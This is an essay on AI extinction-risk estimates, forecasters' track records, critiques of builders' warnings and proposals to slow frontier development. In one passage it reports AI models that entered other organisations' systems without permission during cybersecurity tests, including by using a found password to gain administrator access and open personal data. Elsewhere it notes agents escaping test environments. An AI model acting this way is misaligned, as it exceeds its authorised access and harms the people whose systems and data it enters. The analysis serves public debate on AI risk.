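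The Persuasion Tournament gave superforecasters much longer to consider the arguments, four months in all, and rewarded them for taking part seriously. Their estimates hardly moved. This is the best evidence that ignorance of the arguments isn't the main reason for scepticism. Bengio's history is also consistent with this, since he understood Russell's argument for years and changed his mind only after seeing what ChatGPT could do.

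ESPAI can't settle the matter, though respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines were somewhat more worried. Grace and colleagues also report a much larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% figure is probably a mistake, because another table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%.

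Interviews offer more detail about why people worry. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier labs, four who used to, and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. Another, raised in 17, was that institutions would not be able to keep up.

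Those 20 researchers can't be taken as 80% of the field because of how Field and colleagues chose the 182 people they invited. Some had written papers on recursive self-improvement or intelligence explosions, some had attended workshops on related subjects, and others were contacts of the interviewers or were recommended by earlier participants. The team also looked for critics of the idea, but even critics who write about intelligence explosions have chosen to spend time on the subject.

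The interviews also show how hard it is to separate the effects of knowledge and selection on experts' views. Researchers at the labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One participant attributed the labs' confidence to having seen first-hand how quickly objections to AI turned out to be wrong. But lab employees also said that believers were more likely to leave a university for a lab. An academic said that skepticism was part of university culture, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject there risked being thought "a bit of a crackpot".

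Concern evidently leads people to study the risk, because it determines who takes safety jobs and attends the summits. Studying the risk may also make people more concerned, but the two attempts to change people's minds with arguments had little effect. Following the same researchers for several years would be a better test, because it would show whether they started to worry before or after they started reading about the risk.

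### How good the forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, but many shorter forecasts have already come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. LEAP's forecasts about coding and mathematics come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* *and Development* and from Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. These are some of the results, along with two of ESPAI's milestones:

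| Forecast | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022: AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | AI did so in July 2025 |
| Tournament, 2022: cost of hydrogen made with renewable power in 2024 | $4.50 per kilogram (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 |
| ESPAI, 2023: AI builds a payment website, or fine-tunes a language model, from a brief description | At least a 50% chance by 2028 | Coding agents could do both by 2026 |
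| ESPAI, 2023: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics without further human input | 50% chance only after 2047 | Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, with a mathematician's guidance |
| LEAP, 2025: AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | The same proof, about 14 months after the survey |
| LEAP, 2025: best score on a set of hard programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |

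For ESPAI's mathematics milestone, researchers had to imagine giving an AI system a list of long-standing problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and having it "solve one without more input from humans". The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, but Levent Alpöge guided Claude's work for months, so the proof doesn't strictly meet the description. However, ESPAI counts a task as feasible if a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year. Respondents put the even-odds date for that later than 2047, their even-odds date for machines that do every task better than people. Even with a mathematician's help, the proof came far earlier than that forecast would suggest.

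LEAP's question is simpler to score, because substantial help is enough. A 60% chance over roughly 15 years, spread evenly, works out at about 6% a year:

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6%

So the panel would have given the event roughly a 7% chance of happening as soon as it did. A single event that unlikely proves little, but the surprises in the table about mathematics or software are all in the same direction. Across four AI questions in the tournament, including the one on the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

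In spring 2026, LEAP's experts also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a person. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

The programming score is a little less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five out of only 15 problems. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three.

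Forecasters have also overestimated some technologies. They were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and individual forecasters did no better overall than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. ESPAI's respondents had become more cautious about AI for a while, giving later expected dates in the newer rounds for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey.

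### Why being wrong about speed is not the same as being wrong about risk

The forecasters who missed AI's progress may also have underestimated its danger, but the one doesn't follow from the other. The risk by 2100 depends on whether sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then and on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. Take someone who gives an 80% chance of its arriving this century and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. If the events of 2026 convince her that it is certain to arrive, her estimate rises from 4% to 5%:

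80% × 5% = 4%

100% × 5% = 5%

A twenty-year error in predicting when advanced AI will arrive makes little difference to a forecast that runs to 2100. It matters much more for Hubinger's ten-year estimate, because AI that arrives in 2047 can't cause a catastrophe by 2036.

Faster progress could also raise the second probability by leaving less time to make the systems safe. LEAP's experts think so, since they estimate that the risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. They should therefore move towards the higher figure if progress turns out to be rapid. But the rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best people at physical work, and no mathematical proof can show that it will.

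METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot that separates the two questions. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When they had to assume that AI was already better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the two groups almost agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

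The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about what would follow. The pilot covered extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of Covid, or world energy use halving or doubling in a year. The median expert gave every such event more than an 18% chance, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but a gap remained. Superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent the worst outcomes. Eighteen people are too few to represent anyone else. But in a separate project that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, progress in many AI capabilities was also not a major source of their disagreement. The sceptics said they would learn more from seeing AI systems seek power in harmful ways.

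According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people in the tournament who did well on the questions whose answers are now known were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than people who did badly. Few of those questions were about AI, though, and none were about whether people could control it.

The superforecasters' poor record on AI is still a reason to give their 0.38% estimate less weight. They had put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2030 at 1%, while the experts had put it at 9%. If the superforecasters thought extinction unlikely partly because they expected slow progress, that reason no longer has much support. How much their estimate depended on it is unknown, and they would have to answer the question again for anyone to find out.

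### What 241 language models answered

In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave ESPAI's broad question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of ESPAI's researchers. When asked to choose the most likely cause from a list of four, the models chose loss of control in 88% of answers.

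If these were 241 independent judgments, their agreement would be impressive. The standard deviation of the answers was 4.6 points, so chance would make the average uncertain by only about 0.3 points:

4.6 / √241 ≈ 0.3

But that calculation works only if the models make independent mistakes, which cancel out. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which includes newspaper articles about Hinton's 10–20% estimate and very possibly ESPAI's published results. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of the explanations they gave with their answers. Companies also use similar methods to shape how models respond to sensitive questions. If the shared text is wrong, all the answers will be wrong in the same direction, and asking more models won't correct the error.

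In Kauk's results, the typical answer rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which are usually the most capable. This might suggest that the models' answers reflect more than published estimates. But newer models, which also tend to be more capable, did not give higher answers than older ones. Their answers were only closer together, as one would expect if they had been trained on more of the same material. As a better test, Kauk proposes leaving published estimates out of a model's training and then asking it again.

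## How much the builders' testimony proves

Few people outside the field know that the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, but Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is famous, largely because he helped invent the technology. Building a technology does make someone worth listening to, but much more on some questions than on others.

Builders know most about how AI systems behave and how well anyone can control them. Hubinger drew on this kind of knowledge when he admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Builders have a smaller advantage in predicting the speed of progress. AI experts in the Persuasion Tournament assigned higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than superforecasters did, but they too underestimated progress. Training neural networks also does little to prepare builders to judge whether governments would step in, or whether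 people would notice a dangerous system in time. Their expertise therefore covers only part of what an estimate of extinction risk depends on.

Inside knowledge is also of little use to the public until the insider shares it. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon named no project that anyone could shut down and offered no emails or examples of ignored warnings. She quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg as saying that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information" about either company. Readers therefore mostly have to trust Coxon's judgement.

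Anthropic gave more specific information in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four of its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models had aims beyond their tasks or had tried to evade oversight. Unlike a colleague's dread, an incident like this is something outsiders can investigate, and they can dispute the company's interpretation of it.

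The other reason to take builders seriously is that they seem to be speaking against their own interests. American courts normally exclude hearsay but can admit a remark that would have cost the speaker money or exposed him to prosecution, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. A scientist who says his life's work may kill people gives up some pride in it, and Bengio has described how the prospect of that loss kept him from facing the argument about AI's dangers for years.

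This suggests that the builders are sincere, but they could still be wrong. They may also be tempted to exaggerate, because people who think their invention could end history can feel that their careers mattered. And the public hears from an unusual selection of builders, because reporters have no story to write about an engineer who puts the risk at 1% and goes back to work.

### The charge that doom is marketing

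Some critics argue that the warnings serve the builders' interests. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds the hype it depends on. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the term to Coxon and Hubinger. On this view, a machine that could destroy humanity sounds worth a large share of society's money. Serazio adds, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), that customers will assume software capable of wiping out civilisation can also manage their emails. The tech critic Paris Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue agents bring publicity and impress investors.

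The timing of Hubinger's post made people suspicious. He published it in September 2026, weeks before Anthropic first offered shares to the public, and Axios reports that many readers saw it as either a public relations disaster or deliberate "fear marketing". Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest share offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

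The charge can mean that the builders are lying, or that they believe what they say and it happens to help sales. Seymour and Serazio make only the second, milder charge. Seymour doesn't doubt Coxon's and Hubinger's good faith, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". The warnings could still be true, just as a man who sells smoke alarms may be right about the fire risk. But if warnings are good for business, the people who profit from that business deserve no extra credence for making them.

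It is less clear whether warnings of doom are in fact good for business. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked people who analyse or invest in companies. Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P said the end of civilisation didn't come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. The investor Paul Kedrosky said other investors feared that doom talk would lead the White House to take a stake in the company they had invested in, which would dilute their shares.

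These are a few people's impressions. The offering succeeded, so the warnings didn't scare off too many buyers, but nobody can tell how it would have gone without them. The warnings also had consequences that no marketing department would want. The AI critic Gary Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. According to Lichtenberg, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post.

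Hubinger's admission is also a poor advertisement, because a company selling a powerful product would want customers to believe it could control the product. Sean O'Kane, an editor at TechCrunch, made a similar point in a discussion summarised by 于 (2026) in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？*, saying that the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, looked less like polished publicity than like companies failing to understand their own models.

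Marketing also can't explain why the academics in ESPAI were as worried as the people in industry. At most, it explains why companies tolerate or encourage talk of a danger that many people sincerely believe in.

### What Coxon gave up

When he resigned, Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," and the next day he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of the shares in their pay package. If he had stayed, he would have owned his first shares in early November. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on November 19, the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026).

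Coxon gave up money that he could have had by keeping quiet for two months. His remaining shares in OpenAI are the one complication, since they could gain if talk of doom raises the value of AI companies in general. But someone trying to raise OpenAI's share price would be unlikely to accuse the company of irresponsibility by name, as he did, so the charge that his warnings were marketing fails.

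His sacrifice isn't evidence that executives who stay are sincere. Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. He still runs Anthropic, and his wealth depends heavily on its share price, so he benefits if investors take his warnings as proof of how powerful the product is. He may still mean every word, but the public can't infer that from anything he has given up to say it.

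An executive could offer better evidence by holding back a profitable model while competitors released theirs. Calling for rules that bind every company is a much smaller sacrifice, because the executive loses no ground to competitors if governments agree and loses nothing if they refuse.

### The complaint that Hinton spoke too late

When Hinton left Google in 2023, some former employees were more angry than grateful. Meredith Whittaker had organised staff against Project Maven, a contract to build image recognition for American military drones. She says Google forced her out in 2019, but the company says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said he hadn't come to the rallies or offered support when Google turned on her, Timnit Gebru and Margaret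 Mitchell, and that people who keep silent at such moments are "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns". Fortune (2023) reported that Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, was also upset that he hadn't spoken out during his decade of influence there.

That May, a CNN interviewer asked Hinton whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Gebru. According to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, he said their concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. He also thought it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

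Whittaker replied that the harms Gebru described, which fall hardest on black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers, can be existential for the people who suffer them. She and Hinton were using the word differently, since a biased system can ruin a person's life without threatening humanity's survival. "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong," Whittaker said about leaving first.

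Hinton has a good defence against the charge that he should have warned about extinction sooner. According to Fortune, he told interviewers that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and he couldn't have warned of a danger he didn't yet believe in. But CNN had asked about his colleagues. He could have defended their right to publish their research without sharing their worries, and he didn't say whether he wished he had.

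None of this affects whether Hinton is right about AI. If anything, a man who changes his mind at 75 about the work that made him famous is more convincing than one who has always predicted disaster. But the complaint matters for how soon the public hears such warnings. If senior people wait until they retire, warning the public falls to employees with more to lose. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, while the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.

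### If somebody else would have done it

Hinton consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. That would have required another researcher to make the same discoveries at about the same time, which is less plausible the more he deserves his Nobel Prize. The excuse is easy to believe from most engineers at a frontier lab, whose employer could soon replace them, but harder to believe from Hinton, who championed neural networks for decades while most of the field expected them to fail.

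Other people, including Bengio and LeCun, were working on the same ideas, and computers were getting cheaper every year, so somebody would probably have developed them eventually. But if that had taken five years longer, people would now have five more years to work on alignment before superintelligence. Some of that time would have been hard to use well, since researchers would have had no powerful networks to study.

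Even when it is true that someone else would have done the work, saying so excuses too much. A chemist who makes nerve gas for a dictator can say that another chemist would have taken the job, and the other chemist could say the same. If that excused them both, nobody would be to blame for making the gas. One person's refusal might have achieved little, but that doesn't make it right to take part.

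It also treats everyone else's choice as fixed. Whittaker answered that workers can refuse together: "Without people doing it, it doesn't happen." That is true, but a joint refusal is difficult to arrange, and more so across borders. Hinton told CNN that he hadn't signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause because "if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't", and it would be very hard to check whether they had.

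Hinton's excuse is that his work made no difference, because his replacement would have done the same. The frontier labs make a similar argument for staying in the race, but they assume that their work makes a large difference, because their replacements would be more reckless. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams thought it was far from obvious that George should accept, because he would have to spend his days on something he believed was wrong. Many people at the labs don't share George's difficulty, since they also expect AI to do enormous good.

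Anthropic has made this argument to investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that the company presented even its share offering as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. For the argument to work, a careful company has to do more good by sometimes winning than harm by making everyone hurry. Suppose that a careless company with no serious competitor would create a 14% risk of catastrophe. A careful company then joins in and has an even chance of finishing first. Because both are now rushing, the risk is 20% if the careless company wins and 10% if the careful one does:

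50% × 20% + 50% × 10% = 15%

The careful company is safer, but the world is still slightly worse off because it joined the race. With a little less hurry or a better chance of the company winning, the world would be better off. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the history isn't encouraging. Seymour recalls that fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which was also an attempt to put AI in safer hands, and each attempt added another competitor.

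A careful company also has to stay careful under pressure. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its success depends largely on building the best models and that their abilities might outpace its safety measures. Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead. Employees who overestimate how reckless competitors are will also overestimate how much good they do by staying.

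### Newport's demand that they stop

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks people who believe AI is dangerous should stop building it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he says Anthropic's staff are describing a weapon of mass destruction that they probably can't avoid deploying by accident.

He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. He writes that companies could keep their chatbots and stop developing these agents with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", because most customers want something else.

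This is a good reply to the claim that a careful company must either race or leave the field, because the company could give up the riskiest work and keep selling ordinary products. But Newport probably underestimates the cost. Customers pay for agents that can finish long tasks by themselves, and the same abilities make an agent useful for hacking. He also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. Hubinger and Christiano fear that they could, through automated research, so removing the hacking tools wouldn't satisfy them.

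Newport's demand is hardest to answer for people who accept the builders' estimates. Anyone who thinks their work adds to a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone needs a very strong reason to continue, and "our competitors are worse" is a strong reason only if it is true and staying helps. Builders who continue aren't necessarily lying about the risk, because they may sincerely believe that AI is safer when careful people build it. Their salaries and shares also give them a financial motive to believe this.

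### How many builders feel regret

Frances and Pennington wrote that "many experts" who helped develop chatbots feel remorse. Among the well-known builders, Bengio comes closest to this. Many others may feel remorse but have never spoken to a reporter. Nobody has counted them or settled how many people qualify as having helped. The size of that group matters because five remorseful people would be 10% of 50 but 0.1% of 5,000.

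The proportion matters because a few builders would probably feel regret even if AI were harmless. Suppose that 1,000 people made important contributions to chatbots, and that 1% of people in any field come to regret their work for one reason or another. About ten of the 1,000 would then be regretful, and the chance of there being none at all would be tiny:

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.004%

Journalists could therefore almost certainly find a remorseful builder whether or not AI was dangerous. The public would learn very little from hearing that there are ten, but 300 would be real evidence that something about this technology troubles the people who know it best.

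The closest thing to a count of builders with regrets is the July 2026 letter in which lab employees asked for ways to slow development. According to Lichtenberg, its more than 1,100 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. They are clearly concerned, but people can want a technology to arrive more slowly and still be proud of building it. The letter also doesn't show how many of the employees who didn't sign disagreed with it.

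A survey could settle the matter. The researchers running it would first have to decide who counts as a contributor. They could list the people who wrote the main papers behind chatbots, from early work on deep networks to the transformer and training on human feedback, and add the technical staff whom companies credit in their reports on each major model. The list should include people who have left the industry, because regret may be why they left.

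The team would then draw names at random, send an invitation that didn't mention regret, and pay people enough that most of them answered. It should be independent of the companies and promise anonymity, because current employees could be risking their jobs. The main question could be: "Knowing what you know now, would you do the same work again?" Other questions should ask separately about guilt, about fear for the future, and about which consequences people had in mind, because someone may regret the effect on jobs or schools and never think about extinction. Respondents should also say whether they own shares in an AI company. If 400 people answered and 10% said they wouldn't do the work again, the margin of error from sampling would be about three percentage points:

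2 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 3%

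## What researchers want done about the speed of development

Neither regret over creating chatbots nor an estimate of the risk settles how fast AI should be developed. Of two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, one may want slower development to give people time to make AI safe, while the other may oppose it because they think it would delay cures for diseases or let a careless developer take the lead.

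In the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slightly more chose faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%), while 27% chose the speed at the time (the shares exceed 100% because of rounding). In the same survey, 47% of those asked the broad extinction question gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

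Since respondents got their questions at random, the two results can be compared. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress also gave a probability of 10% or more, some worried people are left over:

47% − 35% = 12%

At least about one in eight researchers saw a serious risk but did not prefer slower progress, and the real share could be much higher.

Researchers agreed more about safety research, with 70% wanting society to give it higher priority. The Decoder, a technology news site, called this a "broad consensus". But at least 35% of researchers wanted more safety research without preferring slower progress. This position is easy to hold because more safety research doesn't require anyone to stop what they are doing. The 70% figure is therefore poor evidence that researchers would support restrictions on AI companies.

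In the University College London survey of 2024, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% favoured it, according to Tech Brew (2025). This result is compatible with ESPAI's and doesn't show that the group was more cautious, because the two surveys asked different questions. Someone content with the speed of progress in 2023 would have counted as neutral in ESPAI but could still have opposed developing AI "as fast as possible", as could someone who wanted slightly faster progress. Both surveys are too old to reflect what researchers think after the incidents of 2026.

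### The survey of November 2026

On November 7, 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey team's own account is hard to trace, so the sponsor, the number of people invited, the response rate, the exact wording of the questions and any estimates of catastrophic risk remain unclear.

It is tempting to compare "more than half" with ESPAI's 35% and conclude that opinion has swung by at least 15 points. But a different set of answers could produce most of that change by itself. Suppose the new survey offered no option to keep the current speed, and that half of the 27% who chose that option in 2023 would have picked "slower" instead:

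35% + 27% / 2 = 48.5%

Nearly half would then favour slowing down without anyone having changed their mind. The word "frontier" could matter as well, because it refers to a handful of companies. A university researcher might want those companies to slow down and the rest of the field to speed up.

The choice of people could have an even larger effect, as it did at the Harvard talk. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's essay, reports that attendees at an October 2026 event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, generally did not see recursive self-improvement as a good thing, "to put it mildly".

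Some of the change since 2023 is probably real. Agents have broken out of test environments, and AI has advanced much faster than researchers expected. But two surveys that may differ in sample and wording can't show how large the change is. AI Impacts could measure it by repeating its 2023 question.

### What the joint statements ask for

Researchers have also signed joint statements. The four best known contain very different requests, though reports often treat such statements as petitions for the same thing. The shortest is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023. The most recent is *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of the AI companies launched in July 2026.

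| Statement | What it asks for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4, enforced by governments if necessary | Tens of thousands of people, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI be "a global priority" | Hundreds of scientists and executives, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei |
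| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio and Russell, with politicians, religious leaders and celebrities |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies |

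People had many reasons for signing the pause letter, which covered propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control over civilisation. Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, contacted the first hundred signatories and found that relatively few of those who replied feared an imminent threat to humanity. Many did not expect the six-month pause the letter demanded to happen, and signed to draw attention to how fast the companies were moving.

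The extinction statement has the opposite weakness. Its signatories agreed that extinction was a risk worth reducing, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but the statement proposed no policy, so Sam Altman could sign it and keep training models. Two and a half years later, the superintelligence statement called for a ban. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

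Many of the industry's leaders returned to sign *Pacing the Frontier*. It received 1,134 signatures on its first day, July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and about 250 more people have signed since. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own company. Fortune (2026) reports that one of their central concerns was that recursive self-improvement combined with poor alignment could leave people little time to notice a model's wrong aims before it had built its successor.

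The signatories wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time", though they did not ask anyone to slow down. They said the world lacks the means to buy time because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The tools they want would presumably include ways to check whether a rival has really stopped. When Hinton declined to sign the pause letter, he thought such checking would be very hard.

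Comments that some signatories added in a personal capacity show how much disagreement this wording allows. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants a slowdown to be possible, and said he had signed to help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Sutskever warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse", so he could reasonably oppose any particular plan.

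Signing a statement also doesn't commit a company to anything. In September, Axios reported, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI was training a more powerful model at the time. When Musk joined Altman in backing Amodei's call for a slower pace, The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raised the possibility of a "strategic retreat". The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that binds everybody would keep the leading company ahead. In November, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had signed *Pacing the Frontier* four months earlier.

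The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but they think people can be better prepared when it comes.

### How much risk is acceptable

People who want a slowdown can point out that no other industry would be allowed to run a 5% risk of killing everyone affected. Aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. In 1999, the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, withdrew it in the United States after finding that it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one child in 10,000. A 5% risk of human extinction is 500 times as high, and the harm is far worse.

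The best reply also comes from medicine, where a surgeon may well perform an operation that kills one patient in twenty if the patient would probably die without it. Around 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that better science might cure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI capable of building itself could bring "enormous good for the world in science, healthcare, and beyond", while increasing the risk that people lose control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in promoting these benefits, but many researchers with no AI products to sell agree about them.

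But the comparison with surgery fails in two ways. First, humanity isn't dying, so it could wait for a safer operation, even though many individual patients can't. Second, a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The wording varied, which may explain much of the spread, and people may have been thinking about jobs or schools instead of extinction. But nothing in the polls suggests that the public has agreed to take the risk for the benefits.

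Opponents of a slowdown also say that the 5% estimate is too uncertain to justify restricting an entire industry. ESPAI's percentages are rough, but that doesn't make the risk smaller. The true figure could be 0.5% or 20%. A regulator who had no idea how often an aircraft would crash wouldn't let it carry passengers. The objection is more persuasive against a precise rule, such as a law that takes effect at 5%, than against caution in general.

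A survey can avoid some of this difficulty by asking people to compare the risk with what they would tolerate, since they don't have to agree on a number to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed people who work in national security this way for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, and 61% felt that the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the work, said the recent incidents in which companies lost control of their models all happened after the survey closed, and she was sure they would have influenced the results. These respondents aren't AI researchers, but the question would suit a future round of ESPAI.

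### Rivals who might not stop

Even people who consider the risk intolerable may oppose a slowdown that only some countries observe. Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

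Governments' positions are poor evidence of what their scientists want. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking experts in both countries which risks worry them and which remedies look promising. Its authors expected many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but hoped to find some unexpected agreement. They also note that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum earlier that year, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

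*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates how much depends on rivals, using a mathematical model of a leading developer and a follower. The final period of rapid progress, called the takeoff, lasts either 18 or 36 months at full speed. These are the resulting probabilities of catastrophe:

| Length of takeoff at full speed | Everyone races | Only the leader pauses | Both pause for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
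| 18 months | 80% | 29% | 6.7% |
| 36 months | 87% | 49% | 26.1% |

In the model, a leader that pauses alone to work on safety reduces the danger considerably, provided it pauses at the best moment. This counts against the claim that pausing is pointless unless everyone pauses. But the follower overtakes it after about 12 months, so the leader can't pause for long.

The probabilities of 80% and 87% are far above most researchers' estimates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a similar model and finds that coordination lowers the risk by 69 percentage points if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, but by only 21 points if that chance is 25%. A government would accept much more disruption for the larger reduction.

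A pause does not automatically reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the danger that builds up with time from what it calls step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Step hazard depends on how far AI advances, regardless of speed. If developers learned nothing during a pause, this danger would be just as great when they resumed.

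### Expected deaths with and without a pause

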